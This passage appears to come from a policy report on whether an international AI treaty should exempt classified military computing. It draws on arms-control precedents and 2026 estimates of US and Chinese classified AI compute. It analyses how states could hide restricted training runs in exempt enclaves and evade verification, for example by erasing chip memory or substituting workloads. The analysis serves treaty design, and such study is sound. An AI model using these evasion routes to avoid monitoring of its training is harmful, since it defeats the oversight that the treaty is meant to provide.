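If motives are unreliable, other states can try to deter cheating. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which prevents a forbidden project from succeeding, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens severe penalties such as the draft's sanctions and military action. It calls the resulting attitude "verification at gunpoint", meaning that a state must prove to others' satisfaction that its chips are safe or risk losing them. An exemption from inspection is hard to reconcile with this because it frees the state from having to provide that proof.

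Deterrence might work even without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a mechanism called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states refrain from bids for AI dominance because they expect their rivals to sabotage any attempt. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

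Threats of this kind are less convincing against an enclave than against a commercial data center. Attackers would have to know which military site held the restricted project. Computers without outside connections are harder to attack remotely, and a strike on a military base could start a war. The threat of sabotage may even encourage displacement by giving a government a reason to move its most valuable training to the sites it can defend best.

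Other states could instead threaten to resume their own training, but this deters a violation only if they would be willing to do it. In Gan's main example they are, because falling behind would be worse for them than a riskier race. Gan also considers the much higher dangers assumed in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where an immediate race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would then rather keep waiting than answer a violation by racing. The other country can foresee this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from violating the agreement. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

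Leaders who are too frightened of AI to cheat may also be too frightened to respond to cheating by racing to build AI themselves. They would need penalties that do not involve building more AI, such as sanctions, cutting off chip supplies or sabotage. Cutting off chips is probably the most useful against an enclave, since it limits what the state can train and does not require attacking a military base. But it works slowly against a state that has already filled its enclave with chips.

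## How states used exemptions in earlier arms-control agreements

Governments have negotiated exemptions from arms control since the 1960s, and historians can now check how some governments used them. After the 1963 test ban, the nuclear powers moved their testing underground, where the treaty allowed it. In 1990 the Soviet Union put army divisions under naval command and claimed that their tanks were exempt from a new treaty's limits. The evidence is weaker for submarine fuel, Indian uranium and chemical defense laboratories, but these cases suggest other ways an exemption could help a weapons program.

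### Nuclear tests underground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on August 5, 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country where they take place.

The three governments had wanted a complete ban but could not agree on inspections. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required visits to suspicious sites. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year while Washington asked for seven, and that both numbers were political judgments. The negotiators then exempted underground tests, the only kind that required such visits. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had already noted in their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*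 (1963) that a ban permitting underground tests would not require on-site verification.

Testing then moved underground almost completely. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's table *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* gives these totals for the three original parties:

| Period | Atmosphere or under water | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1962 | 453 | 93 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 |
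| 1964–2006 | 0 | 1,199 |

The first row includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The four explosions above ground in 1963 were American safety experiments carried out before the treaty was signed. The three countries averaged about 30 explosions a year up to 1962 and 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, when the last of them stopped testing. The treaty therefore changed where they tested but did not reduce how often they tested.

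The United States had begun to move its testing underground before the treaty. In 1962 it carried out 57 of its 96 explosions underground, and *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) dates its last atmospheric test to November 4 of that year. The Soviet figures are better evidence that the treaty caused the shift. In 1961 and 1962 the Soviet Union conducted 136 tests in the atmosphere or under water and only 2 underground. After a year without tests, it conducted 9 underground in 1964 and then between 14 and 24 each year until 1977.

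Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, reports that the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff made a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground testing program a condition of their support for the 1963 test ban treaty. President Kennedy promised the Senate that the program would go ahead, and senators approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. In 1971 a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, said the tests since 1963 had made two new missile systems, Poseidon and Minuteman III, far more effective than they would otherwise have been.

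Underground testing could only partly replace atmospheric testing. The Joint Chiefs expected to lose the ability to test very large bombs and the effects of explosions on missile silos. Norris and Cochran estimate that American tests released about 180 megatons, 141 of them in the atmosphere. By their figures, the average underground test had about one-fourteenth the yield of the average atmospheric test.

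In 1974, 11 years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty exempted underground nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those tests to 150 kilotons. The limit took effect in 1976, but the 1974 treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, 16 years after it was agreed, after Washington insisted on stronger verification. Negotiators who plan to exempt military computing now and cap it later are likely to face similar delays.

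The comparison with AI is weakest on the test ban's greatest success, the reduction in radioactive fallout. Fallout depends on where the explosion takes place, so the treaty reduced it even though testing continued. A restricted AI model is much the same whether engineers train it in a commercial data center or on an army base, so moving the training would bring no comparable benefit, apart from any protection that the base's isolation might provide. Chips in an enclave can also do the same calculations as commercial chips, whereas underground explosions could not reproduce every atmospheric test.

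### Soviet tanks under naval command

Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on November 19, 1990. The *CFE Treaty* (1990) was meant to limit their combined forces between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains to 40,000 tanks, 60,000 armored combat vehicles and 40,000 artillery pieces. It also set limits on aircraft and helicopters. Equipment east of the Urals was exempt.

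During the last months of the negotiations, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. This was legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty. The Soviet High Command also reassigned three motor rifle divisions to naval command and gave 813 tanks to a new coastal defense force. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces, so neither its limits nor its routine inspections applied to this equipment.

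Other governments noticed as soon as they saw the Soviet figures. On the day before the signing, delegates in Vienna exchanged books listing their countries' forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, they compared the Soviet book with figures Moscow had given in July 1988. American officials told President George H. W. Bush that between 20,000 and 40,000 items were missing. The number of Soviet sites open to routine inspection had also fallen from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, because units that no longer held listed equipment did not qualify.

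Most of the gap had a legal explanation. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had sent Washington details of the transfers five weeks before the exchange. By January 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists history, American intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of the gap to between 2,000 and 3,000 items, so any concealment was much smaller than first feared.

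The reassigned divisions were a different problem, because Moscow openly listed them and disputed only whether they counted. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the Soviet Union initially left out over 6,000 items of equipment in naval and coastal units, the Strategic Rocket Forces, civil defense and internal security organizations. Corrected Soviet data in February 1991 still excluded almost 5,500. The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet reading, and Secretary of State James Baker announced that Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate for approval.

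The two sides settled on June 14, 1991, without either having to give up its interpretation. The Soviet Union accepted separate, legally binding obligations:

- It could keep its naval and coastal equipment up to the declared numbers, but had to remove as much from its forces elsewhere in the treaty area: 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces.
- Other states could demand challenge inspections of the naval and coastal units.
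- The Strategic Rocket Forces could keep up to 1,701 armored personnel carriers outside the treaty's limits, but no tanks or artillery.
- All other listed equipment based on land in the treaty area would count "irrespective of assignment", unless the treaty or an associated document specifically exempted it.

American officials accepted the exemption for the rocket forces partly because they wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to be well guarded if the Soviet Union became unstable. The exemption is a useful precedent for an enclave because the parties recognized a security need but still limited the amount and type of exempt equipment.

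Moscow also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 items east of the Urals by the end of 1995, less than 30 percent of what it had moved there. Foreign inspectors could not visit, but the work had to leave evidence visible to satellites. Six weeks before the deadline, Russia announced that it would not finish in time because of the cost. In 1996 the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000.

An AI agreement could adopt the rule on assignment almost unchanged by counting every chip, whichever ministry operates it. Establishing how many chips a state had before the agreement would be harder. American and Soviet inspectors could track new missiles by watching factory exits, but existing equipment needs a baseline like the 1988 figures. Nobody has such a baseline for where the world's AI chips are. Scher and colleagues propose phasing in their agreement, which would give a state more time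 to move chips into classified sites before the limits applied.

Distance made the Soviet transfer less threatening than an equivalent transfer of chips would be. Tanks beyond the Urals were thousands of kilometers from Germany, and a Russian general later said that years in the open had left the equipment there useless. Chips can train a model equally well in a remote data center, and engineers can send the model anywhere, so limiting chips in one region would achieve very little. The dispute also arose before ratification, when the other governments could still withhold a treaty that Moscow wanted. They would have less influence over a state that moved its chips after an AI agreement took effect.

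### Fuel for submarine reactors

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But the treaty does not forbid non-explosive military uses of the material, such as powering a submarine.

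Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than nuclear explosives. According to InDepthNews, the clause came from countries that had helped restrict safeguards to peaceful activities and then took part in negotiating the model agreement between 1970 and 1972.

A state that wants to use the clause must tell the IAEA about the activity. It must confirm that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not use it in explosives while safeguards are suspended. The two then agree on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will be suspended. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful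 use. The IAEA must agree to these terms, but it has no power to approve the military activity itself or to demand classified information about it.

Australia is negotiating such an arrangement for eight nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its security partnership with the United States and Britain. Australia gave the IAEA preliminary design information in March 2023. The talks were still under way in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy, Vienna, 2026), so the case does not yet show whether a state would abuse the exemption.

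Critics object mainly to the reactor fuel. A submission that the IAEA circulated to its members puts the amount at 4 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 nuclear devices at 25 kilograms each. Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, thinks the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programs will exploit critical weaknesses in the safeguards system. The AUKUS partners reply that the reactors will arrive as complete, welded units, and that Australia has no plant to turn their fuel into weapons material. The UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025) adds that the treaty's drafters had foreseen naval reactors.

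Brazil is building its own reactor and follows a different procedure. Article 13 of its safeguards agreement provides for "special procedures" while a submarine or prototype reactor uses nuclear material. The IAEA (2024) reported that its staff had visited facilities and proposed measures that would protect sensitive information but still give assurance that Brazil was not diverting the fuel. This arrangement is closer to lighter inspection than to a full exemption.

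South Korea has since joined them. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports that Seoul formally asked for talks in September. The Australian Embassy, Vienna's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026) records that the board discussed the three countries' naval programs as separate agenda items on November 18. A clause that no state had used for half a century has become important to three states within a few years. Drafters of an AI treaty should therefore not assume that an exemption is harmless just because nobody plans to use it at first.

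Part of the procedure could work for chips. A ministry could withdraw a stated number from ordinary monitoring, report their types and return them after a fixed period. But to divert fuel from a working submarine reactor to a bomb, a state would have to take the submarine out of service, open the reactor and process the fuel chemically. Chips can switch to restricted training without leaving the enclave, and the two uses are hard to tell apart, so a record of the chips' location would not reveal a diversion.

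### India's domestic uranium

An exemption can help a weapons program even if no forbidden activity moves into the exempt facilities. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has nuclear weapons, so for decades most suppliers refused to sell it nuclear fuel. In 2005 it agreed with the United States to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones. Under the 2006 separation plan, India would place 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building under IAEA safeguards by 2014. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, along with its fast breeder reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium. India would decide whether to classify any future reactor as civilian or military. In 2008 the main supplier countries lifted their restrictions, and India could import uranium for the safeguarded reactors.

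In *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (2006), the physicists Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana argued that fuelling civilian reactors with these imports would let India use more of its own uranium to make plutonium for weapons. They estimated that Indian mines produced less than 300 tonnes a year, at most two-thirds of what the civilian and military programs needed together. In December 2005, the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam had already urged the government to classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian and save domestic uranium for the arsenal.

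The quantities make the argument plausible. One of India's smaller power reactors uses roughly 35 tonnes of natural uranium a year. A heavy-water reactor run for weapons can make about 0.9 kilograms of plutonium from each tonne, and a simple bomb needs about 5 kilograms. Importing fuel for one of these smaller power reactors could therefore free enough domestic uranium for about six bombs a year.

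India could make those extra bombs only if a uranium shortage was limiting its arsenal. Ashley Tellis argued in *Atoms for War?* (2006) that it was not, because India had enough uranium in the ground for any arsenal it was likely to want. He attributed the shortage to slow mining and milling, which India could correct without imports. A state also needs reactors to irradiate the uranium and plants to extract the plutonium. Independent estimates still attribute most of India's weapons plutonium to two research reactors, one of which closed in 2010. They show no clear sign of the surge that the critics feared, though outsiders cannot track uranium from Indian mines into unsafeguarded reactors.

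Governments could make the same kind of substitution with computing. The hypothetical defense ministry described earlier bought more chips so that its intelligence work could continue during the forbidden training run. It could instead have moved that work to a commercial data center and trained the model on the chips it already had. Monitors would then see no unusual chip sale, and every check of the data center would find only lawful government work.

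To prevent this, negotiators would have to limit the enclave's total capacity or ask a government to explain why it still needed as many classified chips after moving work out, which could expose secrets. The Indian comparison also understates the problem in one respect, because a reactor uses up its uranium and the government has to keep supplying more, while chips that a ministry frees once can train one model after another until they wear out.

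### Small amounts of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets states make small amounts of the most dangerous agents for research, medicine and protection. Defense laboratories use them to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. Each state may hold no more than 1 tonne of these "Schedule 1" chemicals in total, and may not acquire more than 1 tonne in a year. The convention's verification annex adds limits for each type of site:

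| Site | Limit | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per state | Reaction vessels of at most 100 liters each and 500 liters in total | Declarations, inspections and monitoring instruments |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kg a year | Declarations and inspections |
| Approved research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | 10 kg a year each | Declarations and inspections |
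| Laboratories for research or medicine, but not protection | Less than 100 g a year each | None |

The total for vessels excludes those of 5 liters or less. A state must declare a new small-scale facility at least 180 days before it starts operating. Each year, the state must also report what the facility made and what the state plans to make there.

The 1-tonne limit restricts how much agent a state can have, and the limit on vessel size restricts how fast it can make more. If each batch yielded 50 kilograms, for example, the facility would need 20 batches to produce a tonne. A state that decided to break the convention would have to run many batches or install larger equipment, and inspectors might notice either. For AI, a training threshold corresponds to the weight limit and a capacity cap to the vessel limit.

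No public evidence shows that a state has used its permitted facility to build a chemical arsenal. One reason is that the 1-tonne allowance is too small for war. By comparison, Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that wanted an arsenal would do better to hide a factory. Syria left chemical weapons activities out of its declaration after it joined in 2013, and inspectors spent years trying to establish what was missing.

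Even a small allowance could support secret research or an assassination. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain attributed the attack to Russia. Investigators learned of the agent from the attack, not from routine inspections. Using it as a weapon was illegal, but Novichok agents were not then on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the limits and declarations for that list did not apply to them. The convention's members added them in 2019.

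The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest model for a capped enclave with a declared inventory, but its cap has two advantages over a cap on chips. First, the amount of nerve agent needed for a battlefield has stayed roughly constant, whereas better methods steadily reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI ability. Second, a small chemical allowance cannot produce an arsenal, whereas a single successful training run in a small enclave could be enough because the state can copy the restricted model to every large computer it owns.

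Inspectors would also find less evidence of a training run than of chemical production. Laboratories can identify chemical residues in pipes and vessels long after production, but operators can erase a chip's memory in moments. An inspector who arrived after the run would therefore need records that the operators could not have altered.

### Cases that never came to light

These five cases cannot show how often states abuse exemptions, because a state that secretly moved an activity into an exempt site would be missing from the historical record unless someone discovered it. Inspectors did not uncover banned work at an exempt site in any of the five cases. The nuclear powers openly moved their testing underground, the Soviet Union listed its reassigned divisions in its own data, and India published its separation plan.

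American nuclear testing is a rare case in which we can measure how much outsiders missed. In 1993 the US government disclosed 204 unannounced underground tests. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993) dates them from 1963 to 1990. The Independent's *Secret US nuclear tests* reports that they were kept secret mainly to hide them from Moscow. Norris and Cochran note that outside researchers had already found 111 of them, mostly by searching seismic records. The researchers had missed 93, or 46 percent, even though almost all American tests took place at one well-known site in Nevada. The tests were legal, and Soviet intelligence may have detected more of them than the researchers did. But a training run produces no seismic signal, so outsiders might miss a larger share.

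The absence of known violations at exempt sites is weak evidence that states have complied. If ten states had each run a forbidden program at an exempt site, and each program had an independent 10 percent chance of being discovered, the chance that all ten would stay hidden is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The absence of known abuse at permitted chemical facilities is reassuring mainly because the limits there are so low.

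The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 permits work on dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, and it has no inspectors. After joining, the Soviet Union built a huge weapons program and hid it for years, partly under the cover of civilian research. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned the program's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

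Exemptions can look worse than they are because historians write more about disputes than about routine uses, such as a laboratory testing gas masks with its permitted 10 kilograms of nerve agent. Nobody can observe what would have happened if negotiators had refused an exemption, either. If the 1963 talks had insisted on a complete ban, they would probably have produced no treaty, and testing in the atmosphere would have continued.

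Daley calls the analogy between AI and earlier arms control "methodological, not strategic", meaning that governments can learn from the old cases how to verify an agreement, but not whether they will want one. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that neither could gain a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union could not have won a war in Europe with the 933 tanks in its naval and coastal units, and it eventually gave up an equal number elsewhere to save the treaty. A government that hoped for lasting dominance from AI would be less willing to make a similar concession.

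## Classified AI computing as it stands in 2026

The United States already runs commercial AI models on classified networks, and in May 2026 the White House approved a $9 billion request to buy chips for US intelligence agencies. The Chinese military runs commercial models too. No public record shows either government training a frontier model from scratch at a classified site, or moving training there to avoid a limit on training. Public records list the companies involved but seldom the number of chips, so most estimates of size have to start from spending or power figures.

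### Supercomputers at the nuclear laboratories

The most reliable figures come from the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which publish the specifications of their largest machines. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is on a classified network and has about 44,500 AMD chips. Each is roughly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, for a total of about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Livermore uses the machine mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, but its chips can also train AI models. El Capitan is almost 3,000 times the size limit for undeclared clusters in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

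Venado, a smaller machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory, has 2,560 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told congressional leaders in a letter that researchers there had used it to run o3, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models. Venado could in principle perform 10^25 FLOP in about three months, but Lehane describes only running a finished model on it.

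Lehane calls Venado an exception and complains that the government has underinvested in such computers. OpenAI would profit if the government bought more of them to run OpenAI's models. The letter asks for a dedicated supply of "strategic compute" and compares it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. A reserve of chips would presumably stand partly idle until an emergency. If the reserve were in an exempt enclave, the government could start a forbidden training run there without buying hardware or interrupting its intelligence work.

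### The $9 billion request

In May, The New York Times reported the request for intelligence agencies in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Officials quoted in the article said the agencies run their classified AI mainly on Amazon's cloud, which lacked facilities for Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips. These chips need a great deal of electricity and special liquid cooling. Without the chips, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks.

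Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, but the administration was also moving $800 million from other programs to buy computing capacity sooner. The Senate's 2027 defense bill was still a committee draft in mid-November. It would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Congress puts the details of most intelligence spending in a classified annex, so the public may never learn whether the agencies received the full $9 billion.

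Neither amount comes with a number of chips, but 2025 prices allow a rough conversion:

1. The $9 billion has to pay for facilities as well as chips. Suppose that half of it, $4.5 billion, buys chips and servers.
2. At about $31,250 each, $4.5 billion buys 144,000 H100s.
3. Blackwell chips are better value. A rack of 72 does as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 180 H100s. If the rack costs $3.5 million, near the middle of analysts' estimates, each H100-equivalent costs about $19,400, and $4.5 billion buys about 231,000.

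The request would therefore buy roughly 140,000 to 230,000 H100-equivalents, and the $800 million would buy 13,000 to 21,000. The weakest assumption is that half the money goes to chips. If the agencies spent all of it on chips, these estimates would double, but secure buildings could easily take more than half. The chip shortage may also have raised prices, which would lower the estimates.

The reported shortage does not show how much computing the agencies already had, because officials described a lack of the newest chips and an agency can train models on older ones. The shortage is still weak evidence against a large secret training program at the CIA or the NSA, since an agency with tens of thousands of modern chips could probably have spared a few racks to try out ChatGPT.

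### Comparison with commercial clusters

Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest known AI cluster in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, hardware costing $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. It also found that the computing power of the leading clusters had been doubling every nine months. If that rate continued, the largest commercial cluster would have about a million H100-equivalents by December 2026.

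| Computing | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,600 | Published specifications |
| $800 million moved from other programs | 13,000–21,000 | Calculated from prices |
| El Capitan | 44,000 | Published specifications |
| $9 billion request | 140,000–230,000 | Calculated from prices |
| Largest commercial cluster, March 2025 | 200,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Largest commercial cluster, December 2026 | About 1 million | Projection of Epoch AI's trend |

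The $9 billion would buy between a seventh and a quarter of the capacity of the largest commercial cluster, probably spread over several sites. That would be a handicap in an open race, but it would matter much less under an agreement that held every company to a training threshold, because the state would need only enough chips to exceed that threshold.

Amazon has larger plans of its own, announcing in 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on computing for US government customers. This would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and unclassified government regions, enough to power about 870,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus's 1.5 megawatts per 1,000, or 1.3 million at Koopmanschap and Barten's 1 megawatt per 1,000. Amazon has not said how much of this will be classified, but even a quarter would power at least 217,000. The agencies may spend part of the $9 billion purchase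 on Amazon's new data centers, so adding the two together could count some of the same computing twice.

### Commercial clouds inside secure buildings

Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) began offering a Secret-level cloud to contractors on June 30, 2026. That summer, Amazon also offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits toward its cloud services. The credits are discounts, so their value is a poor guide to the number of chips. The contractor cloud matters more for moving restricted training into classified computing, because a treaty that exempted classified work by contractors would exempt part of a commercial company's cloud.

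A month later, the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos agreed to install CoreWeave's AI platform in buildings accredited for the most sensitive intelligence. Constantin (2026) argues in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the constraint is clearance rather than chips. This is consistent with the officials' account. Commercial data centers had Blackwell chips, but the agencies could not use them for secret work because companies cannot quickly convert an ordinary data center to classified use.

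That delay also makes it harder to move restricted training into classified computing, though arrangements like CoreWeave's could shorten it. CoreWeave rents chips to the biggest AI developers, so their engineers might already know the software in the secure building and could move a training run there with fewer changes. The government could also waive its own security rules if it were in a hurry.

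### Running, fine-tuning and training

An agency can run a finished model, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of data), or train a new one from scratch. These need very different amounts of computation.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of intelligence reports would therefore take

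6 × 100 billion × 1 billion = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 15,000 times as much as fine-tuning it. Running at half their peak speed, 1,000 H100-equivalents would finish the fine-tuning in 20 minutes and the full training in seven months.

Further training can be much larger than this. Developers also improve finished models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding success, which can take a substantial share of the total computation. A state could copy a company's lawful model into an enclave and continue training it there until it exceeded the limit. This form of displacement is cheaper than training a model from scratch, which is why it is important to examine what the Pentagon does with the models it buys.

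#### Running commercial models

Most of the public evidence concerns running models rather than training them. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to Fortune (2026), it reached those networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, which supplied the secure software, and AWS, which supplied the cloud. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy AI on its classified networks. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes the stated purpose as "lawful operational use".

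OpenAI had reached its own agreement in February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, describes a cloud-only service. OpenAI operates the safety systems around the model, and its security-cleared engineers assist the government. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

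If OpenAI keeps control in this way, its staff might notice an attempt to use the system for something else, and they could disclose it or refuse to help. But they can see only OpenAI's own service, so they would not notice a training run on other chips in the same building.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also suggests that the Pentagon depends on companies for its best models. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. By September, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). But the NSA kept using an Anthropic model with White House permission. The government would have had less need to make that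 exception if it had a comparable model of its own.

#### Adjusting models for the military

In September, Vincent reported that officials were using "military-tuned" versions of frontier models. These run on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved its version of ChatGPT for unclassified use. The models are evidence that companies adapt their products for the military, but not that any training took place in an enclave.

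One official told Vincent that they could do as much work in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, which did not allow users to build AI agents. Another said they used GenAI.mil for anything they could. These are only two opinions, but the first suggests that the government struggled to give its staff even the ordinary features of commercial AI.

Contract documents raise the possibility of deeper changes to AI models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build AI prototypes for the military. In one document, The Intercept (2026) found a request that OpenAI supply a custom model with "minimal refusal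 rates", meaning one that would rarely decline an order.

OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that this wording is in their contract. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said it had rejected the wording in an early draft. It had also promised in February not to supply models without safety training. Even if the request had succeeded, OpenAI could have made such a model by fine-tuning an existing one in its own data center.

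The clearest plan for training inside classified sites became public in March 2026, when MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, language models on classified networks could process classified documents but were not trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarizes the procedure. The companies would bring a copy of a model into an accredited data center and train it there. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to test the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

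This would probably be fine-tuning, since it starts with a copy of an existing model. At the scale of the example above, it would use less than 1 percent of the 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow for further training of existing models. The government would also have an innocent reason to do it in an enclave, because the data are secret. But the project would give the enclave the software and trained staff that a larger run requires. It would also give the government a ready explanation for any training that outsiders detected there.

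### Chinese procurement records

The evidence from China consists mostly of requests for proposals, the notices in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) asks companies to bid for contracts. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, draw on thousands of AI-related documents that the PLA published over three years. They found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but the examples they describe are small:

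- In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 H100s for work on infrared and electromagnetic modeling. A cluster of that size would fall just within Scher and colleagues' limit for undeclared chips.
- In July 2025, another request sought a server with Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. A typical server holds eight, which together equal little more than one H100 at 16-bit arithmetic.
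- In July 2024, a PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. If every core hour were an hour on an A100, this would equal about 360 H100s running for a year. Suppliers normally count the much slower cores of ordinary processors, so the real figure was probably far lower.

None of these would support a frontier training run. The laboratory that wanted the 16 H100s planned to use existing models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Other PLA units asked for DeepSeek models to translate documents, control groups of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA is adopting commercial models and that, to their knowledge, companies rather than the government develop China's most capable AI.

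They also warn that the documents do not show the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. The PLA may not advertise its most sensitive purchases, and many notices require Chinese technology, so a count of American chips would miss part of its computing. An army that wanted to hide a training cluster could buy the chips through a state-owned company or rent them from a commercial one. Although the records are good evidence that PLA units run and adapt commercial models, they can't reliably show whether a large classified cluster exists.

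### Why there is no displacement to find

Without a treaty, neither the American nor the Chinese government has a limit on AI training to evade. Companies in both countries can train large models in their own data centers, and the military can buy the results or, in DeepSeek's case, download them. Training the same model in a classified enclave would cost more and take longer.

A treaty could reverse this calculation. If companies could not train models above 10^25 FLOP, the military could no longer get a more powerful model by waiting for the next commercial release. It would have to do without one or train it itself. So governments' present reliance on companies does not show that they would refrain from restricted training under a treaty.

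Public records would not necessarily reveal the change either. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the contracts' safeguards and had not explained how it uses the tools. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name does not mean that the office is building superintelligence. The office has become less open since the letter. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that its website now names only two leaders and that spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for command and intelligence. That makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the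 office recruits a team to train models.

The spending could be equally hard to detect. At the H100 price used above, the 8,000 extra chips the hypothetical defense ministry bought for its forbidden run would cost about $250 million. In May, the White House was moving more than three times that much between programs, and the transfer became public only because officials spoke to reporters.

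## Capacity caps and how much training they would allow

A capacity cap would stop a government from legally adding thousands of chips to a classified site. The delay it would impose on a forbidden training run depends mainly on the training threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a cap could delay the run by a year and still leave the military thousands of chips, but if it is 10^24, an enclave of ordinary size could exceed the threshold within days.

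### From chips to training time

The time a training run takes is the total computation divided by the speed at which the chips actually work:

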